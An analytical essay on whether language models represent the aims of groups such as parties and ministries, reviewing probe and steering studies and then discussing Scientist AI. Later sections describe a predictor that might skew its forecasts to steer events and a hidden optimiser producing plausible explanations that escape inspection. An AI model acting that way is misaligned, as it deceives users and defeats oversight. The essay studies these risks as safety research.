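A language model could contain several kinds of information about a collective actor. One is a label, which gives the actor's position, such as its place on a map or a left-right scale. Another is a stereotype, which links a type of actor with typical opinions and behaviour. A third is the actor's goal, which can be used to predict what it will do in new circumstances, including when its usual methods stop working.

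Researchers look for such information with probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = θ · x

where x is a list of numbers describing the activity of one part of the network, and θ is a list of weights that the researchers fit to cases where they know the answer. According to Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, earlier researchers had used linear probes to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Such a probe can find France on the map without any information about what France wants.

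Kim and colleagues asked three fairly small models to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians and fitted probes to the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores. For politicians left out of the fitting, the best probes' estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

The same probes, with no further fitting, also estimated the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. News outlets are organisations, so the models seem to place individuals and some collective actors on the same scale. However, the slant scores came from panels of people who rated articles, so the probes may have measured how readers see an outlet, which could differ from what its owners are trying to achieve.

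Kim and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of θ to the networks' activity. This made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative, even on a car workers' strike that took place after the training data ended. The result is evidence that the models can extend a political viewpoint to a new subject, but not that they can predict what the union or the car makers will do.

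As a control, Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, prompted models to reverse the letters of a politician's name instead of producing a political statement. Probes could still recover the politician's ideology, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 in three models, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. Much of the information apparently comes with the name. This suggests that the probes detect a label, since a politician's aims are irrelevant to reversing the letters.

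The label was harder to find for European politicians. For 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, the correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.67. The earlier period doesn't explain the gap, because probes did about as well for members of Congress from those years as for recent members. Nourji suggests that English-language training data may mention European members less often. If so, a predictor's labels will be worse for actors that people have written less about, such as small states and obscure companies.

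If a model used the ideological direction to predict what people will do, steering along it should also change simulated decisions. Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* tested this on several tasks. According to Nourji's summary, the direction transferred to detecting political bias but not to simulating voting preferences. Hu, Yang and colleagues' *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* warns that studying political opinions along a single axis can confuse different concepts. A direction that looks like ideology could partly represent style, region or religion.

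### A party's voice without its aims

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied party rather than individual ideology, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly, the model Llama 3.1 8B identified an author's party from a single tweet 64 per cent of the time. A probe of the model's internal activity, given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, scored the Republican tweet higher about 94 per cent of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no partisan content, but the model seems to contain more information about party than appears in its answers.

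Tam then steered the model as it completed sentences about 150 disputed subjects. When steered to the left, it wrote that Medicare for All would mean comprehensive health insurance for every American. When steered to the right, it wrote that the programme would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, but Tam could not trace the quotation to him. The model repeatedly attributed invented quotations to real people from the political side it was steered towards.

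Some of Tam's examples suggest that the steering direction is more like a label for who is speaking than a representation of what a party is trying to do. Republicans in Congress spent years trying to repeal Obamacare, the 2010 law that extended health insurance. Yet when Tam steered the model toward the political right, it completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with a warning about higher costs for sick people and a list of medical associations that opposed repeal. If the direction had represented what the Republican Party wants, the completion should have favored repeal. These are a few examples from a large set, and stronger or more precise steering might work better.

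*The Amplifying Mirror* studies a model that had already been trained further to be a helpful assistant. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares this model with the version before that training and argues that the partisan structure remained intact. A bland answer about a party is therefore poor evidence that a model has no label for it.

### Models that vote like parties and states

A more demanding test is whether a model can predict what a collective actor does, though a model can partly succeed by using stereotypes. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) uses language models to reconstruct how people vote from their social and demographic profiles, and describes the models as containing an implicit mapping from these profiles to plausible beliefs and choices. Such a mapping can forecast an election quite well without representing what any party or voter is trying to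 achieve.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) came closer to testing predictions of new actions. The researchers had language models play 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 votes from 2024. The developer of Llama 3, one of the models, says its training data ended before the first of these votes. The researchers described each proposal to the models using speeches from the parliament's political groups, with the names removed. The best model scored 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1, where always predicting the most common vote scores 0.666.

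A smaller model shows how much the party label contributes:

| Information about the member | Score |
|---|---|
| None (always predict the most common vote) | 0.666 |
| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name and all other attributes | 0.728 |

Adding the national party gives almost nine tenths of the improvement that comes from adding every attribute, so for most members the party is more useful to the model than age, sex or birthplace. The model has to use the party as more than a label, because it must infer which position on a new proposal suits the party. It could still do so with a stereotype, especially if its training data included votes on similar proposals.

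A further test suggests that the models did not reliably represent what the parties wanted. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite, predictions for centrist groups barely changed, but the models predicted that members of far-left and far-right groups would vote against proposals much more often. The proposals were the same, so a model that reliably represented what these groups wanted should have changed its predictions less, although the new speeches may also have changed what the models inferred about the proposals' contents.

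The best model also almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that the models don't capture the strategy behind abstentions. An opposition group can let its members abstain, but a group trying to secure a majority needs their votes. Real members may also have to choose between their national party, which selects candidates, and their European group, which can help their careers. A model that represented these competing aims might predict some abstentions.

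Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, assigned models the roles of states on the UN Security Council and asked how they would vote on draft resolutions. The best model, GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 0.823. This measure gives each kind of vote equal weight, but only 16 of the 17,430 votes were against and 391 were abstentions, so the score depends heavily on a small number of votes. The records run from 1994 to 2024, and GPT-4o's training data may have included information about many of them. Its predictions could reflect a goal it attributed to each country, a stereotype of the country or a memory of how the country voted.

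States also proclaim principles they do not vote for, so their texts are a poor guide to their votes. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, asked four models to judge 5,555 General Assembly resolutions on their content, without representing any country. All four supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which the assembly adopted by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. GPT-5 supported 96 per cent of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States had opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) had supported. The experiment measured the models' own leanings, not how well they could represent the United States, but it does show that predicting American votes requires more than knowing which resolutions sound reasonable.

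Simulated crises put states in newer situations than routine votes do, but the model is often given the states' goals. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave models profiles of five governments and a list of earlier incidents. In each of two rounds, a model had to choose one economic, one security and one diplomatic action for each government, and explain all three. If a profile describes what a government wants, sensible decisions show that the model can act on the description, but not that it could have inferred the government's aims from records.

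### An experiment with a closed port

None of these experiments tests whether a model has inferred a goal that predicts what a collective actor will do when its usual methods fail, and none repeats the test by Jenkins and colleagues on a language model. That test would be easy to repeat with new stories, which are needed because the shuttle story may be in the training data. But a match between the model's ratings and people's would show only that the model had learned how people talk about groups.

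A better experiment would use invented ministries, so that the researchers know why each one acts as it does. Suppose every ministry buys foreign grain when bread becomes expensive. Some do this to keep bread cheap, whoever is in charge, some because they are following a manual, and some because the current minister wants to help the shipping firms that carry the grain. Suppose the only port then closes.

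| What drives the ministry | What it does after the port closes |
|---|---|
| Its own lasting aim of cheap bread | Finds another method, such as subsidising bakers |
| A rule in the manual | Keeps ordering grain that nobody can deliver |
| The minister's wish to help shipping firms | Pays the firms compensation |

The model would read several years of records about each ministry. These would include one earlier disturbance, such as a rail strike or a change of minister, that gave some evidence of the ministry's real aim. The records would also include newspaper articles that attribute an aim to the ministry. The researchers would choose this attributed aim at random, so the articles would give no evidence of the real one. For example, reporters might write that a ministry that wants cheap bread is building up reserves for a war.

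After the port closes, the model would have to predict both what the ministry will do and what the newspapers will write about its aims. If the model represents only the writers' view, it will predict that the ministry will fill its warehouses with local grain. If it has inferred the ministry's aim, it will predict the subsidy and still predict that the newspapers will write about war. The researchers could then look for the model's representation of that aim and alter it, which should change the predicted action but leave the predicted commentary on the ministry's aims much the same.

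Success with invented ministries would show that a model can infer a group's goal, but not that it does so for real groups. To test that, researchers could collect cases in which a government or company lost its usual methods after the model's training ended, and compare the model's forecasts with the simple prediction that the actor will repeat what it did last time. They should also run each case with the actor's name removed. If the forecasts get much worse, the model was probably relying on what people had already written about the actor. If they stay good, the model must have inferred something useful from the actor's behaviour, and researchers could then test whether that was the group's goal, its leader's goal or a rule.

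## What group agents mean for a predictor built to have no goals

A language model that passed the test with the closed port would have learned what a ministry wants well enough to work out its next move. This is a useful ability in a forecaster, but it may be a worrying one in a system such as Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no goals. The worry rests on three premises:

1. The best explanation of institutional records includes the aims of groups.
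2. To predict from an aim, a system has to work out what the group would do to achieve it, which means searching through possible plans.
3. Such a search could come to steer the predictor's own answers.

If all three hold, a system trained only to explain documents could develop what Bengio and colleagues call "implicit agency", which they designed Scientist AI to avoid.

### Fewer group agents may mean more planners

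Many institutional records can be predicted without attributing aims to the group. Past dealings between countries predict much of next month's diplomacy, and the division of work inside the Bank of New England explains its missing reports better than any aim would. But routines don't predict well what a central bank will do once interest rates are near zero. A predictor will probably need to model somebody's aims to explain at least some institutions.

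Explaining a group's behavior by its members' aims instead of its own does not remove the worry, because people plan too. A predictor that explained a ministry by the aims of nine officials would have nine planners to model instead of one. Only an explanation based on roles avoids modeling planners. Whether groups are agents therefore matters less to this argument than one might expect, although it may affect how large the modeled plans are. A state can pursue an aim for decades with thousands of experts, and predicting it well might require planning on a similar scale.

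### Using an aim without making a plan

Suppose a ministry wants cheap bread and the price of grain has doubled. A predictor could list what the ministry might do, estimate how each step would affect the price of bread, and pick the best. It could also look up 40 earlier governments that had the same aim and the same problem. If 24 of them subsidised bakers, 10 bought grain abroad and 6 capped prices, the predictor can give these measures probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent without knowing why any of them works. This second method uses the ministry's aim only to choose which cases to compare.

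Experiments with AI agents that bargain with one another provide some evidence that such shortcuts work. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) compares two ways of predicting how an unfamiliar agent will respond, given 16 of its earlier games. The first is to show the games to a large language model and ask it for a prediction. The second is to turn them into a table, which includes readings of a language model's internal activity, and fit a statistical model to it. The second method did better by 6.1 percentage points in bargaining and 6.7 in negotiation. This doesn't show that prediction requires no planning, since the language model's internal activity may reflect some planning.

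The shortcut of relying on similar cases fails when there are none, as when a country's only port closes. Including a group's aim helps most in these cases, because in familiar ones a rule often predicts equally well. So a predictor that gains a lot from including group aims will probably also gain from being able to plan.

A preference for short theories also favours search. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that training on varied tasks favours compact search procedures over long lists of memorised responses, because a short procedure can produce very complex behaviour. A table of what every government did in every situation would be enormous, and a general method for finding means to an end could replace much of it. But searching takes computing time that the predictor could use for something else.

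The search could also take place in plain English, where people can read it. The Explainer might propose a short list of plans, such as "the ministry will subsidise bakers" and "the ministry will cap the price of bread", and the Predictor would estimate the probability of each.

### Predicting an agent and being one

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how a trained model could acquire an objective of its own. If planning gives good outputs on many different inputs, training may produce a model that plans, known as a mesa-optimizer, even when the model is only learning to predict the next word. The model's objective has to match the training objective on the training data, but nothing guarantees that it will match elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving offspring, yet people pursue pleasure, love and curiosity.

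A predictor could acquire goals, but it doesn't do so merely by representing a ministry's goals. A chess commentator can work out White's best move without wanting White to win. The predictor would become an agent if the effects of its answers influenced which answers it gave. For example, if the evidence supported a 60 per cent chance of a trade deal, a predictor that favoured the deal might answer 90 per cent so that businesses would prepare for it and the government would find it harder to back out.

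Bengio and colleagues rely on the same distinction. The posterior can include a scheming government, or even a malicious AI, as a hypothesis about the world, while its probabilities depend only on the prior and the data. Giving weight to such hypotheses should also make the whole system more cautious. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large.

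### Training that ignores the effects of answers

To keep the Predictor from developing preferences about events, Bengio and colleagues require its training to be consequence-invariant. This means that training may not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. The requirement rules out rewarding answers for pleasing users, as well as some practices that look harmless.

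Suppose engineers publish forecasts from two versions of a predictor and keep whichever proves more accurate. One version gives a healthy bank an 80 per cent chance of failing, depositors panic, and the bank fails. The engineers would then keep that version, even though its forecast caused the failure. Under the requirement, they must instead choose the version that better explains a fixed set of data. They may add the bank's failure to the data for a later training run, but they can't count it in favour of the version that caused it.

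The paper also states the idea as a symmetry:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here σ is any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent is correct once published, so a predictor with a goal could choose whichever forecast served that goal. To bring the number to 5, it would give "up" a probability of 75 per cent both at 3 and at −3. But exchanging up and down turns 3 into −3, so a predictor that obeys the symmetry and gives "up" 75 per cent at 3 must give "down" 75 per cent at −3. It therefore cannot steer the number towards 5 from both places. It could still steer the number towards 0, because exchanging up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

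Political events rarely have such a neat mirror image. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many useful relabellings exist in realistic cases, and they acknowledge that their requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

Even without any reward for influencing events, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits this probability:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

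R is the largest share that dangerous predictors can make up, before training, among predictors that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before serious harm resulted. If each error independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

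However, errors that come from a single goal are not independent. One hidden goal could produce all 10,000 errors, just as one hidden cause can explain hundreds of records. The theorem does not assume independence, but it is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but have not established this for specific dangers.

Learning to predict groups could make C larger. Suppose, roughly, that describing a competent planner takes 10,000 bits and directing it at the predictor's own answers takes another 30. A predictor that cannot plan is extremely unlikely to acquire both by chance. A predictor that has already learned to plan so that it can forecast governments needs only the last 30 bits, and has about a one-in-a-billion chance of acquiring them. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this case, though they accept that training might favour dangerous predictors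 indirectly, through ordinary features such as capability. They can reply that a planner directed at the wrong target would make bad forecasts, which training penalises, and that they require training to include many questions about harm. Learning to predict group aims therefore weakens their case somewhat but does not overturn it.

### Looking for aims in the explanations

Bengio and colleagues also expect that inspectors could read any aim that can be put into words. If a forecast depends on "the government wants a deal", that statement should appear among the Explainer's proposals. An invented rationale would tend to conflict with the probabilities of other statements, and training penalises such conflicts.

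Group aims should be easy to find, because newspapers state them every day. But almost any explanation of a political forecast will mention somebody's aims, so inspectors could not treat every aim as a warning sign. They would need to look for aims that explain why the Predictor gave its answer, rather than why the event would happen. For example, "the ministry wants higher grain prices" is an ordinary explanation of why a ministry buys grain. It would be alarming if the Predictor gave a low estimate because "a low estimate will keep grain traders calm".

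Bengio and colleagues admit that this leaves a gap, because a network may contain representations that no sentence expresses. An optimiser hidden among them could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They again argue that such steering would require a rare pattern of coordinated errors. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) promises only that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system's confident answers. It might still contain knowledge that its answers did not reveal.

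The safety argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes, among other things, deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the Predictor. For example, a user could ask what a company determined to dominate its market would do next, and then do it. The goal would come from the user, since the Predictor would only have answered a question.

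### Is "the government wants a deal" true or false?

The Predictor works only with statements that are true or false, which excludes "Red is the best color". Bengio and colleagues accept "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", so statements about a person's preferences qualify. They do not discuss whether statements about a government's preferences also qualify.

The design makes it hard to avoid claims about what groups want. When a newspaper writes that the government wants a deal, the Explainer has to include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. For disputed claims, such as moral ones, Bengio and colleagues fall back on the fact that somebody made the claim, and they promise accuracy only for claims that have a definite truth value. Someone therefore has to decide whether a claim about a government's aims has a definite truth value, like a claim about rain, or lacks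 one, like a claim about the best colour.

Asking for a range of probabilities does not help if there is no fact about what the government wants, because the probability would not be about anything. Bengio points out that one can turn an uncertain claim into a definite one by asking whether its probability lies between, say, 90 and 95 per cent. This works for rain because it will either fall or not.

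The comparison below applies the paper's definitions to a case it leaves open, and its authors might not accept the result. Suppose a cabinet has approved trade talks. The prime minister is eager for a deal, while the chief negotiator privately hopes the talks will fail.

| How to treat the sentence | It is true if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the group | The government itself has this aim, and would look for new ways to achieve it | The predictor must take a side on whether groups can have aims |
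| A summary of facts about officials | Enough of the right officials want a deal | Different summaries give different answers |
| A useful description at one level | Treating the government as wanting a deal predicts its decisions in a stated range of circumstances | The same sentence can be true for one range and false for another |

If a sentence about a government's aim in negotiations states a fact about the group, its truth depends on whether the government would try another route to that aim if the talks broke down, not on the negotiator's private hopes. This gives the sentence a definite meaning that is useful for forecasting. But if individualists are right that only people have aims, every sentence that attributes an aim to a group is false, and an accurate predictor would have to give a low probability to some very helpful statements.

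A **summary of facts about officials** avoids that problem, but somebody has to choose the officials. Suppose the predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that most of the cabinet wants a deal, 90 per cent that the prime minister does, and 40 per cent that the chief negotiator does. If it weights these three readings of "the government" at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that the government wants a deal averages 70 per cent. Bengio and colleagues want doubts about meaning to show up as uncertainty in this way. Suppose private papers later prove that the cabinet majority and the prime minister want a deal and the negotiator does not. The average rises to 80 per cent, although nothing about the officials remains unknown. The remaining 20 per cent reflects doubt about what "the government" means, which further evidence about the talks will not remove.

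Read as **a useful description**, the sentence is like a statement about the temperature of a gas. One could replace it with "over the next year, a model that gives the government this aim will describe its decisions in at least 20 fewer bits than the best model that does not." Anyone with both models and the year's records could check whether this is true. The description is also compatible with more detailed statements about the negotiator, who may matter more for predicting leaks than the government's final decision.

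This last treatment seems best for forecasting, because it specifies where one can rely on the aim. However, it does not quite fit the design, which requires a truth value for the newspaper's own sentence, not for a more precise replacement. The meanings of the two sentences could also diverge. When asked what might prove hard in the programme, Bengio said that the meaning of latent statements might drift during training, and suggested checking them against an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. For group aims, that check might only confirm that the Predictor uses the phrase as reporters do.

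### Do the probabilities fit together?

Whatever a hidden cause stands for, the probabilities that involve it should be consistent. If W is "the government wants a deal" and D is "the government signs one", then

P(D) = P(W) · P(D | W) + P(not W) · P(D | not W)

If a predictor gives W a probability of 0.7, and gives D a probability of 0.8 if W is true and 0.1 if W is false, it should give D an overall probability of 0.59. If it answers 0.75 when asked about D directly, its forecast depends on how the question is asked.

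In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven frontier language models already follow this rule. In one item, three sources with different track records report on whether a fictional textile plant will close. The hidden cause is whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability of closure is 11 per cent if the newspaper is careful, 37 per cent if it is careless and 31 per cent overall. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

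The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than two percentage points on average from what their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Averaging repeated answers would not remove these inconsistencies, and neither would a fixed correction, because they varied from item to item. Longer reasoning made no clear difference. Most models did worst when they had to judge several linked claims from words such as "usually", a task that resembles reading the news more than working from stated percentages does.

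Inconsistent answers also tended to be wrong. The average error of the direct answer was two to five times as big where the mismatch was large as where it was small. A large mismatch can therefore flag an unreliable forecast before the outcome is known. But going through the hidden cause did not reliably improve the forecast. It came closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. These models were not trained with a penalty for such inconsistencies, as Scientist AI would be.

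The questions about hidden causes in this test all had correct answers, and none of the causes was a group's aim. Consistent answers about a group's aim would not show that the aim exists, since a model could also be consistent about whether the stars favour a deal. Test questions about group aims would also be difficult to write. Potash asked the models to suppose that a completely reliable check had revealed the hidden cause, and it is unclear what such a check would examine to find out what a government wants.

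### A factory and a dam

Mistakes about a group's aims can make forecasts badly wrong. Suppose newspapers report that a textile company is determined to save its oldest factory. The company has kept the factory open through three reviews, but each time a regional subsidy covered the losses, and that subsidy is now ending. The chance of closure is 10 per cent if the company is determined to save the factory, because it will look for other money, but 90 per cent if it simply keeps any factory that breaks even.

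The reviews are no evidence either way, because the factory would have stayed open in both cases. Suppose the predictor starts with a 20 per cent probability for the aim and then reads four articles about the company's determination. If it treats the articles as independent, and each as twice as likely to appear if the aim is real, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1 and the probability of the aim rises to 80 per cent. The forecast of closure is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26 per cent. But all four articles repeat one press release, which the company would have issued anyway. The probability of the aim should have stayed at 20 per cent, which makes the chance of closure 74 per cent. A town council that relied on the 26 per cent forecast would probably put off retraining the workers.

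Leaving out a real aim can be just as harmful. A water ministry has been trying to build a dam under four successive ministers, two of whom had opposed it before taking office. The funding fell through under each of them, and each time the ministry found a new source: a development bank, a foreign government, a bond issue and a private investor. The investor has now withdrawn, and a fifth minister, who has always opposed the dam, is taking over.

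A predictor that represents only the ministers expects supporters to seek new money 80 per cent of the time and opponents 20 per cent, so with an opponent in charge it forecasts 20 per cent. It gives the ministry's record a probability of 0.8² × 0.2², or about 0.026. If the ministry has a lasting aim and seeks money 80 per cent of the time whoever is in charge, the record has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is 16 times as high. If the probability of such an aim was 20 per cent at first, the record would raise it to 80 per cent, and the forecast would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. A rule such as "apply again to the same lender" would not have led the ministry to four different sources. Villagers in the valley who trusted the 20 per cent forecast might stop preparing their legal case.

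The predictor that gave too high a probability to the textile company's aim can correct its error, because the closure will lower that probability. The predictor with no variable for the ministry cannot, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the evidence. Each time an opponent of the dam took office and then sought money for it, this predictor would have to treat the reversal as one more minister who happened to change their mind.
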